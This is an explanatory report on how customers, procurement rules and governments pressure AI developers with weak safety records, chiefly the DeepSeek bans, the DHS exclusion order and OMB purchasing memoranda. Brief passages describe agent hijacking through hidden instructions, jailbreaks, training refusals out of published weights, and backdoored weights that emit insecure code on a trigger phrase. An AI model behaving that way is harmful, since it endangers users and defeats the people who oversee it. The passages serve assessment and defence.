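# Customer, procurement and government pressure on AI developers with weak safety records

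## What market discipline requires and how a safety record is judged

Customers and governments can put pressure on AI developers by refusing to buy or carry their products, or by attaching conditions to purchases. Several well-known developers have faced this pressure since the start of 2025. Several governments have told their staff to keep products from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers its models as free downloads, off official devices. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense moved to exclude Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, after a dispute over military use. Meanwhile, US agencies have bought Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose safety grades are among the worst in the industry.

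People who worry about AI safety hope that a careless developer will lose business and become more careful to win it back. A lot has to go right for that to happen, and the buyer's complaint may have nothing to do with safety.

### How a model reaches its users

A developer can sell a model directly, through its own app or through an interface that lets other software send the model requests. Often, though, the model reaches users through other companies. A cloud host rents out access to the model on its own machines, an app store distributes the phone app, and a software vendor builds the model into a larger product. A deployer (an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work) makes it available to staff or customers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular comparison of developers' safety practices, describes one such chain, a partnership Anthropic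 announced in November 2024 with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to bring Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's software.

The cloud host can decline to list the model, the app store can remove the app, the vendor can switch to a competitor and the deployer can block the product on its network. Governments can order any of these companies to act, and insurers can decline to cover the consequences of using the model. These refusals differ greatly in reach. The developer loses one customer when a deployer refuses, but an app store can cut off most phone users in a country.

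Customer and government pressure is weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run it without the developer's servers. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its most capable models, so any company with enough hardware can still run them if DeepSeek's app is banned. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the French company Mistral also publish the weights of their most capable models. xAI has released the weights of Grok 1, an older model, but not those of its most capable models.

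### Four conditions

Market discipline means that a developer loses money when buyers, partners or insurers respond to its poor conduct, which gives it a reason to improve. The hard case is the challenger, a developer trying to catch up with the leaders in capability or market share. Examples include xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A challenger has an incentive to save time and money on safety, and may have less of a reputation to lose.

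For market discipline to improve safety, four things have to be true:

1. Buyers can see the difference between safer and less safe developers.
2. They care about it enough to change what they buy.
3. The lost sales matter to the developer.
4. Better safety wins the sales back.

New York City restaurants, for comparison, must post the letter grade from their health inspection where diners can see it. Suppose a restaurant gets a C. Posting the grade meets the first condition, but diners may still come because the place is cheap or open late. Even if some stay away, a kiosk in a railway station may lose little business, since travellers have nowhere else to eat. And an owner has a reason to clean the kitchen only if doing so earns a better grade next time and brings diners back.

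Every condition looks harder to meet for AI than for restaurants. A diner who ignores the letter grade risks his own health, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a faked photograph. Even a well-informed buyer may therefore care more about price and capability than safety. A challenger that gives its model weights away or has a rich backer may also be able to withstand losing a contract. But the first condition must be met before the others can matter, because buyers who cannot tell which developer is safer cannot reward it.

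### What an outsider can learn

A developer's safety record is what the public can know about its models' safeguards, its testing for dangerous capabilities, its security and its handling of incidents. The fullest public comparison is the Index, last published in July 2026. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, intends it to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which is in effect an attempt to meet the first condition.

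The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from research papers, benchmark results, press reports, a survey of the companies, and the model cards that developers publish alongside their models. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against an absolute standard, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain results.

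Safeguards are the refusals, filters and training that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Outsiders can check them fairly well because anyone with access can send the model prompts. On HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five tests scored from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.96, Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 0.87, and DeepSeek's V4 got 0.80. The gap looks much wider on a benchmark that attacks AI agents with malicious instructions, where a lower score is better. Claude scored 44.5, while Grok and DeepSeek both scored about 90. A buyer who looked only at HELM Safety would miss most of this difference. DeepSeek's scores also apply only to the model as DeepSeek ships it. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the published weights, so a user with some skill may be able to train the refusals away.

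Dangerous-capability testing asks whether a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a network. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what the developer chooses to publish about these tests. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that nine biology and two chemistry experts probed the model, and that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated attack on a corporate network. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 has results on biology, chemistry and hacking but none on whether the model could speed up AI research, and it assigns no level of risk. For DeepSeek V4, the institute found no published results in any of the five risk areas it checked. An outsider can't tell whether DeepSeek ran no such tests or ran them and withheld the results. A buyer shouldn't take Anthropic's longer document as proof either, since one reviewer noted that the company has no independent audit.

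Outsiders learn least about security, meaning how well a developer guards its weights, its systems and its users' data. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The public mostly hears about failures. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' chats and access keys. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour of Wiz's first messages but never replied to them. A developer with no publicly known security failures may have good defences or may have been lucky.

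Incident handling leaves more public evidence. In January 2026, Grok users produced sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated the total at about three million in under two weeks, including some 23,000 depicting children. xAI's first public response blamed the users. Eleven days later it announced technical limits, but investigators then found that the standalone Grok app would still make such images. By contrast, after a hacking campaign misused Claude in September 2025, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the targets and published a report, though critics complained that the report had too little technical detail to verify.

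### The grades and how far to trust them

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
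| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The leaders have stayed in front since the Index began. In the first edition, of November 2024, Anthropic had a C and the other five companies, including xAI, had a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum's coverage. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the winter edition, described the top performers as widening their lead. Since then xAI has dropped from fourth place to seventh, and both xAI and DeepSeek have gone from a D to an F. There is so far no sign that bad grades are enough to discipline a challenger. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not return this one, and neither did DeepSeek.

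I would be wrong to read too much into a single drop, however, and so would a buyer.

The summer edition added two indicators to the current-harms domain, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. Part of xAI's fall may come from the new indicators. The gaps at the bottom are also small, with 0.22 points between Alibaba's D- and xAI's F.

Mistral has a more basic objection. It told AFP, in a story NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, that the framework does not suit its practice of letting users download and modify its models. The objection has some merit, since the institute does treat published weights as a weakness. But a company that releases open weights can still test a model for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, and the model card for Mistral's flagship includes no such results. A buyer might also question the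 scores because companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, neither of which bears much on the choice of a chatbot for an office. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in use.

Coverage of challengers is also incomplete. Moonshot AI is not among the nine companies. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies, and the institute kept it for only one more edition.

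Better information would require access that outsiders lack. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public documents rarely contain enough detail for users or insurers to rely on, and that independent auditors should examine developers' confidential records. They describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Disclosure seems to be declining. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.

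### Complaints that are not about safety

Buyers also refuse AI products over data privacy, national security, political content and control over how the products are used. These concerns partly overlap with safety.

DeepSeek's open database exposed people's chats, which was both a privacy failure and a security failure, and the security failure belongs in any safety record. A complaint that a chatbot trains on its users' conversations is only about privacy. It would also do little to distinguish between developers, since all nine companies in the Index do this by default for at least some users.

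Anthropic's Fable 5 is a borderline case between safety and national security. In June 2026, within days of the model's release, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive, citing national security. But governments were already alarmed that Mythos, a related Anthropic model, could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance, which is the kind of capability safety tests are meant to detect.

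An agency that rejects a chatbot because its answers lean left or right is objecting to political content. Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.7 could run a voter-suppression campaign also involve politics, but they are closer to safety tests because they measure what a malicious user could do with the model.

Control over use concerns who decides what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed any lawful use, and insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic presents these limits as safeguards, while the Pentagon sees them as a supplier's restrictions on its customer.

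### Three questions to ask of a restriction

A restriction on an AI developer can be based on origin, meaning the developer's country, or on conduct, meaning something the developer or its model did or failed to do. The distinction matters because origin is a poor guide to safety grades. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French. A buyer who turned away every Chinese developer would lose Alibaba and Z.ai but could still buy Grok from xAI, which has slightly worse grades than either. The buyer may have sound reasons, such as fear that a foreign government could obtain its data, but the refusal will do little to reward safer development.

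Official language often leaves it unclear which kind of restriction is at work, so three questions are worth asking each time:

1. What is its stated ground?
2. What triggered it?
3. What is its condition of readmission, that is, what would the developer have to change for the restriction to be lifted?

The first two answers can differ. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it normally reserves for foreign entities, but it did so after a dispute over contract terms. The third question is probably the most revealing, because it tests the fourth condition. A developer that can return by fixing a leak or publishing its test results has a reason to do so. Anthropic could presumably have avoided its exclusion by giving up its two limits, in which case the pressure favoured fewer safeguards. If a restriction is based on nationality alone, a developer remains excluded however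 safe it makes its models.

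## Bans on DeepSeek in government

DeepSeek's cheap and capable models unsettled the technology industry in January 2025, and governments soon responded, first with device bans, which forbid public employees to install or use a product on government devices or networks. An agency can issue one quickly, without a hearing or a published assessment. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Other agencies and governments did the same over the following months.

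| Government or agency | Date in 2025 | Scope | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | January | Work and personal use | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| NASA | January | Agency data, devices and networks | Servers outside the United States |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Public agencies and critical infrastructure | Leaks and transfer of data across borders |
| Texas | 31 January | State-issued devices | Data harvesting for the Chinese Communist Party |
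| Australia | 4 February | Federal government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea (foreign, trade and defence ministries) | February | Government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| New York | 10 February | State devices and networks | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| Virginia | 11 February | State devices and networks | Data protection, privacy and security |
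| US Commerce Department | March | Government-issued devices | Safety of the department's information systems |
| Czech Republic | 9 July | State administration | Weak data protection and access by Chinese authorities |

Texas was the first US state to ban DeepSeek in government, Fortune (2025) reported. Tennessee and Alabama also brought in bans. The South Korean entry comes from The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The Commerce Department's notice to staff, quoted in TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*, gave its purpose as "to help keep Department of Commerce information systems safe" and called DeepSeek "Chinese based" in the same sentence.

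Virginia's ban affects even students at a state university. George Mason University (2025) told employees and contractors not to open DeepSeek on its equipment, and told students not to use it over the campus network, presumably even on their own phones.

Nearly all the reasons in the table concern where users' data goes and who might read it there. New York also objected to censorship, a complaint about political content. None of the reasons is that DeepSeek's models help with dangerous requests or that the company publishes no results from dangerous-capability tests.

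The bans probably had little effect on DeepSeek. A former government official told FedScoop, a federal technology news site, that agencies had restricted DeepSeek before anyone proposed a formal ban, and that the few who used it may have had good reasons. The official thought Congress would do more good by giving federal staff better AI tools, so they had no reason to turn to "worse Chinese models in the first place".

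In February 2025, Representatives Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app from all federal devices. LaHood argued that no "CCP company", meaning one tied to the Chinese Communist Party, should obtain sensitive government or personal data, as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). They then wrote to state governors urging them to impose their own bans.

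In December 2025 Congress passed a narrower law banning the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A provision of this kind, summarised in the AI legislation database ETO AGORA, allows exceptions for national security work and research if the agency limits the risk.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a June 2025 bill, would have a federal council list AI products from companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and would bar agencies from using them, with some exceptions. A company could get off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controls or influences it. Because removal would depend on ownership and control, a Chinese developer could not get off the list by improving its safeguards, but could do so by changing owners, even if it had no safeguards.

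### How the US government excludes a supplier

The council in that bill already exists. Congress created it through the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the government exclude suppliers and remove their products. The Act grew out of a 2017 directive against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* recounts. An exclusion order stops future purchases, and a removal order makes agencies take out what they already have. The steps, set out mainly in eCFR's *Part 201-1—General Regulations* (2021), are these:

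1. Someone refers a supplier to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which draws its members from a dozen agencies and parts of agencies. A member or the head of any agency can do this, and the council can also act on credible information from outside government.
2. The council investigates. It considers what data the product can reach, how secure it is, whether it sends data abroad, what ties the supplier has to a foreign government, which foreign laws bind it, and whether anyone could reduce the risks.
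3. If the council recommends an order, it must summarise its evidence, including significant evidence on the other side, and explain why milder measures would not do.
4. The council notifies the supplier in confidence, and the supplier has 30 days to object. The council can withdraw the recommendation if the supplier has done enough to reduce the risk.
5. Three officials each decide whether to issue an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the most restricted classified systems.
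6. The official who issues an order notifies the supplier, which can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days.
7. Agencies comply or ask for an exception. The issuing official reviews the order at least once a year, and may narrow or cancel it but not widen it.

An exclusion becomes government-wide only when the officials' orders together cover every agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, then removes the supplier from the contracts that agencies share.

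These rules limit how far the council can rely on a supplier's origin, which is important for DeepSeek. They do not authorise an order "based solely on the fact of the foreign ownership" of an otherwise qualified supplier. The council may consider the supplier's country and its laws, but it needs something more. It is unclear how much more, because the council can count a foreign legal system as a risk in itself.

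The other is the definition of supply chain risk, which is the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, plant unwanted functions in it, extract data through it or otherwise manipulate it in order to spy or disrupt. An AI agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page might count, since an outsider could use the flaw to steal files. A chatbot that tells its own user how to make a poison probably would not, because nobody has tampered with it. Much of what goes into a safety record therefore falls outside FASCSA.

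The government went years without using the Act's exclusion powers. It issued the first order in September 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss data-protection company, and the order applied only to the intelligence agencies and the most restricted classified systems. The government has since invoked the Act against Anthropic, an American company.

### DHS Order 2026-01

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued its order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Secretary Markwayne Mullin acted on the council's recommendation, which remains unpublished. The order covers civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department, but not their national security systems or most restricted classified systems. It doesn't bind private companies or individuals unless they work for the government.

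Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". The accounts of the order describe these grounds:

- DeepSeek is a Chinese company with servers in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems.
- People who open an account on a service that DeepSeek hosts hand over personal information, and the company may also track and "digitally fingerprint" them.
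- Prompts typed by government staff or contractors may carry sensitive data to China, where it could yield "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes.
- The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and researchers have found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* mentions one more reason for the order, a warning that the models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content. This would be the reason closest to an ordinary AI safety complaint, but other detailed accounts of the order leave it out, so it is hard to know how much weight DHS gave it.

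Only the first ground for the ban depends on DeepSeek being Chinese. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that concerns about privacy and mass data collection could also apply to other AI models, including American ones. Every major chatbot receives its users' prompts, but according to DHS, DeepSeek differs because the Chinese government can demand to see them.

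The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but none of the accounts of the order defines this phrase. It surely includes a help-desk tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's servers, and probably a tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American company's machines. It might also include another developer's model trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs, or a payroll program that contains no AI but was partly written with DeepSeek's help. On the widest reading, an agency would have to remove all four, though it may have no way of finding out that the last two were developed using DeepSeek.

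Contractors have to work this out for themselves. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains their duties under the standard clause in civilian contracts. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or any subcontractor has supplied the government with DeepSeek products or anything created using DeepSeek, or has used such products while carrying out the contract. It must report any it finds within three business days. It must then submit a fuller report on what it has done about the problem within another ten, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The programmer's employer might therefore have to file a report even if the payroll program can stay.

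Agencies that need DeepSeek can ask for an exception. They must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and explain how they would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, rules on each request.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to apply. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, oddly four weeks before the public could read the order. DeepSeek had 60 days from receiving notice to appeal. If DHS notified the company in July, as the rules required, that period also ended in September.

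DHS will review the order within a year and annually after that, as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) notes.

### The military and intelligence orders

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and the Director of National Intelligence have also excluded DeepSeek. Their orders appear only as entries in a spreadsheet on the government's contracting website, and neither gives any reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The government also gave no public reasons for its 2025 order against Acronis, saying only that it had explained the basis to the company in a private notice, according to the text quoted in another Wiley alert, *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*.

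The government may have good reasons not to explain an order. The evidence could be classified, and publishing it might reveal how the government obtained it. But without an explanation, other developers can't tell whether the Pentagon has found a hidden flaw in one of DeepSeek's models or simply dislikes buying from China. If there is a flaw, neither Moonshot AI nor any American company running the same model can learn from it.

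The orders also differ in scope. The civilian order is the broadest because it covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations. A vendor whose tool contains a DeepSeek model may therefore have to withdraw it from the Department of Agriculture, while its position at the Pentagon is less clear. One would expect the Pentagon to have the stricter rule, and without stated reasons the difference is hard to explain.

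### A DeepSeek model on American servers

Suppose a contractor summarises benefit claims for a civilian agency. It downloads the weights of a DeepSeek model and runs them on its own servers in Virginia, with no connection to DeepSeek. Which of the risks cited in the DHS order would remain?

Most of these concerns disappear. The contractor's staff don't open accounts with DeepSeek, so the company doesn't collect their personal details or fingerprint them. The claims stay in Virginia. Nobody uses the iPhone app, so its flaws don't matter. Chinese officials could still demand access to DeepSeek's servers, but they would not find the agency's data there.

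The warning about malware still partly applies. The contractor can check the downloaded files for hidden programs, but it is much harder to check what the weights will make the model do. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a prompt, and then to write code with a security hole in it. No test reliably finds such a trigger, and the Chinese government could in principle order DeepSeek to plant one before release. But DHS seems to have offered little evidence of this. In the passage quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, DHS follows its claim that the models may contain malware with the research on the iPhone app. Flaws in an app are evidence of careless engineering, not of tampering with the weights.

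If DHS did warn of biased or harmful output, moving the model from a server in Hangzhou to one in Virginia doesn't remove that risk either, because any dangerous advice the model gives would be the same. The contractor can add its own filters, but the model needs them more than most models do.

So the order is well founded for DeepSeek's app and hosted service, but much less so for copies of the model that others run. Yet it appears to treat them alike, and the contractor in Virginia would have to stop using the model unless the agency obtained an exception.

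Blocking the hosted service also does the most for security, because a civil servant with a phone could paste a confidential document into it in seconds. The order therefore has some value, but it covers more than most of the reasons given for it justify.

### Could DeepSeek earn its way back?

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body for AI, reported that DeepSeek's models had resisted hijacking and jailbreaks poorly in its tests. In a hijacking, an attacker slips instructions to an AI agent through the material it reads. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Both weaknesses matter to a government agency, even one that runs the model on its own machines.

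The bans in the table all came before this evaluation, so they could not have relied on it. DHS could have, since it issued its order ten months afterwards. The Center is also part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has a seat on the council that recommended the order. Bot Mutiny gives a partial list of the sources in the order's footnotes, which includes DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by NowSecure, a mobile security firm, but not the evaluation. DHS may still have cited it, but the published accounts of its reasons mention neither hijacking nor jailbreaks. Nobody outside government can tell what the military and intelligence orders are based on.

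DeepSeek could address some of DHS's concerns, but it can't exempt itself from Chinese law while it remains a Chinese company. It could repair the iPhone app within weeks, collect less information and stop any tracking of its users. It might even rent servers in the United States, though DHS could object that staff in China would still have access to them.

DeepSeek could instead fix the weaknesses the Center measured. It could train its next model to resist hijacking as well as the best American models do, and publish tests for biological and cyber risks. These changes would be a real gain in safety but would address almost nothing in the order, except perhaps the warning about harmful content that MeriTalk reports.

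FASCSA allows for readmission. If it considers this practicable, the council can tell a supplier what steps might lead it to withdraw its recommendation, and the officials can later cancel an order. DeepSeek may have received such a list in confidence, but the public can't know, because the council's notice need not become public even after an order and no court can review the council's decision on whether to offer such steps. A confidential list would give DeepSeek a reason to improve, but not other developers, who can't see it.

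The order therefore doesn't meet the fourth condition for market discipline, that a developer can win back lost sales by improving safety. It probably doesn't meet the third either, since DeepSeek gives its models away and had few federal customers to lose.

### The accusation of distillation

The US government has also complained about DeepSeek's conduct. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The agencies accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Beijing has dismissed such claims.

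DHS can't have relied on the advisory, because it had issued its order more than six weeks earlier. Distillation is also mainly an offence against the American companies whose work the Chinese developers are accused of copying, and it has little bearing on whether an agency can safely use the resulting model. A developer could in principle answer the complaint by no longer copying, but the advisory is only a warning, so there was no ban to lift.

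The six Chinese companies in the advisory all face the same accusation, but DHS named only DeepSeek in its order. If the concern is Chinese law, that law also binds Alibaba and Moonshot AI. DHS may have named DeepSeek because it is the best known of the six, or because there is better evidence against it, such as the research on its app. An agency official could replace DeepSeek with another Chinese model without breaking this order, although other rules might prevent that.

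Some governments restrict a broader range of technologies. Texas updated its list of prohibited technologies in January 2026 after a threat assessment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Texas updated Prohibited Technologies List for state employees and devices* (2026), the update covers payment services, online shops, streaming, and network hardware as well as AI. Such a list is more consistent than a ban on one company, but it treats a chatbot much like a shopping app, as a channel through which data might leak, and doesn't address safety issues specific to AI.

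### Should origin stand in for conduct?

The best argument for origin-based bans is that testing cannot remove a government's legal power over a developer. Even if DeepSeek's service passed every security test, the Chinese government could later demand its stored prompts or order a change to the software, and DeepSeek might have to comply and keep quiet about it. The test results, though accurate, would then be of little use. The company's good intentions would not help, because the danger is that it would have no choice.

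A second argument is that a developer's country of origin can serve as a proxy for conduct that a buyer can't check. Car insurers similarly charge young drivers more because they can't watch how each customer drives, and age is a rough but useful guide. DeepSeek has given buyers little evidence to judge it by, and has published no dangerous-capability tests for its latest model. A security official who can't inspect the company might reasonably reject its product, especially if a comparable one is available from a country whose courts he trusts.

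Both arguments are persuasive for a service that runs on DeepSeek's own servers, where the company holds the data and can change the software at any time. They are weaker for downloaded weights, because the buyer holds the data, the model stays the same after the download, and the buyer can test it for as long as they want. The model could still contain a hidden trigger. That risk could well be decisive for a model that writes code for a power station, but it seems a weak reason to ban one that summarises public documents.

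Car insurance gives young drivers a reason to drive carefully, because they pay less after years without an accident. The bans give Chinese developers no similar incentive to make their models safer, since a clean record doesn't earn them more lenient treatment.

A developer's nationality is still a poor guide to safety, since a rule against Chinese companies wouldn't cover Grok, which also has a weak safety record. This doesn't matter much if the ban is meant to protect data from the Chinese government, but it matters a lot if anyone expects the ban to make AI safer.

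China objects on different grounds. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that Beijing opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security and politicising technology and trade, and promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Mao has a point about breadth, since DHS extended the order to products that may never send any data to China. But her quoted remarks don't address the central claim that Chinese law would let the state obtain data held by DeepSeek. A week earlier, Beijing had also proposed limiting exports of certain advanced AI models, so it too regards them as a matter of national security.

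### The trade blacklist

The US has not yet added DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would probably hurt the company more than bans on government use. American companies need a licence to export to foreign organisations on the list. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as national security risks. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had held off adding them (carried by Aaj TV as *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms*, 2026). The report's two sources said the administration was trying to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

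According to MEXC's *U.S. Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek and 100+ Chinese Firms Despite Security Concerns* (2026), a summary on a cryptocurrency exchange's news page, the committee's grounds were support for Chinese military operations and attempts to obtain American chips illegally. Both are serious accusations about conduct, and apparently have nothing to do with unsafe models.

A listing could make it harder for DeepSeek to get the hardware it needs to train and run its models, whereas the DHS order would lose it at most some customers in Washington. On Reuters' account, the listing was delayed because of the relationship the White House wanted with Beijing that summer, not because of anything DeepSeek did, so better safeguards would not have affected the decision.

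## Safety terms in government purchasing rules

Governments can also write conditions into their contracts that any AI supplier must meet to make a sale, whereas the bans on DeepSeek leave the company with little it could fix. An agency could require strong safeguards or published tests for dangerous capabilities, but the US rules now in force contain hardly any such conditions. They deal mainly with political neutrality and the protection of government data.

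### How a purchasing rule works without a statute

The government is a customer, and customers can choose their terms without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The president or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules by which US agencies buy and use AI, instructs the agencies, and the agencies put the terms to suppliers. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about pensions:

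1. The agency invites bids and lists what every bidder must provide. A bidder that leaves something out isn't eligible.
2. The winner signs a contract whose clauses turn the requirements into promises.
3. During the contract, the supplier hands over documents to show that it is keeping its promises, and reports certain changes and failures.
4. If the supplier breaks a promise, the agency can demand a correction, stop using the chatbot or terminate the contract.

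The law review article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls OMB's documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. GSA can act even faster by issuing a class deviation, which replaces part of its published regulations with new text, and formal rulemaking can come later. GSA's buyers must follow the new text, as GSA (2026) instructed them during an overhaul of its rules.

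A developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through a reseller, can ignore all of this.

### The White House rules

OMB issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. The White House (2025) presented them as a remedy for unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), known as M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. It requires them to carry out impact assessments and publish an annual list of their AI uses. Vendors supply the information agencies need for the assessments.

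The second, M-25-22, sets minimum requirements for buying AI. It requires independent evaluation of the systems agencies acquire, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). Agencies should also consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product. Both memoranda are instructions to agencies, so a vendor that can't meet their requirements mainly risks losing the sale.

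In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

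OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, tells agencies how to apply the order. Since 11 December 2025, they have had to ask anyone who offers them a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
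- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

Of the four, only the card could give an agency much information about a model's safety, and OMB doesn't say which risks it must cover. A card with no results on biological weapons or hacking would still satisfy the request.

An agency can ask for more information only if it bears directly on the two principles. For example, it can ask which outputs the model's safety filters block, though the purpose is to find out whether the filters slant the answers. It can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Under that wording, a developer might have to disclose a safety measure it adopted to comply with European Union or New York State rules as a possible source of bias.

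The memorandum allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, provided they say so in advance. An agency could therefore give extra points to a bidder whose card reports thorough tests for dangerous capabilities, but OMB doesn't require this.

A vendor that breaks the principles gets a chance to correct the problems an agency identifies, and agencies must write their contracts so that they can terminate them if the vendor refuses. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that the vendor might also face debarment from federal contracts or a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The requirement to correct problems is a true condition of readmission and concerns the model's conduct, but it covers only political bias and inaccuracy.

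The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It also doesn't apply to models obtained under a free, open-source licence, so an agency that downloads a model's weights only has to check them under its own procedures. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before they extend them. Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for stricter AI purchasing, calls the exception for existing contracts a massive loophole, because most of the leading developers already had contracts.

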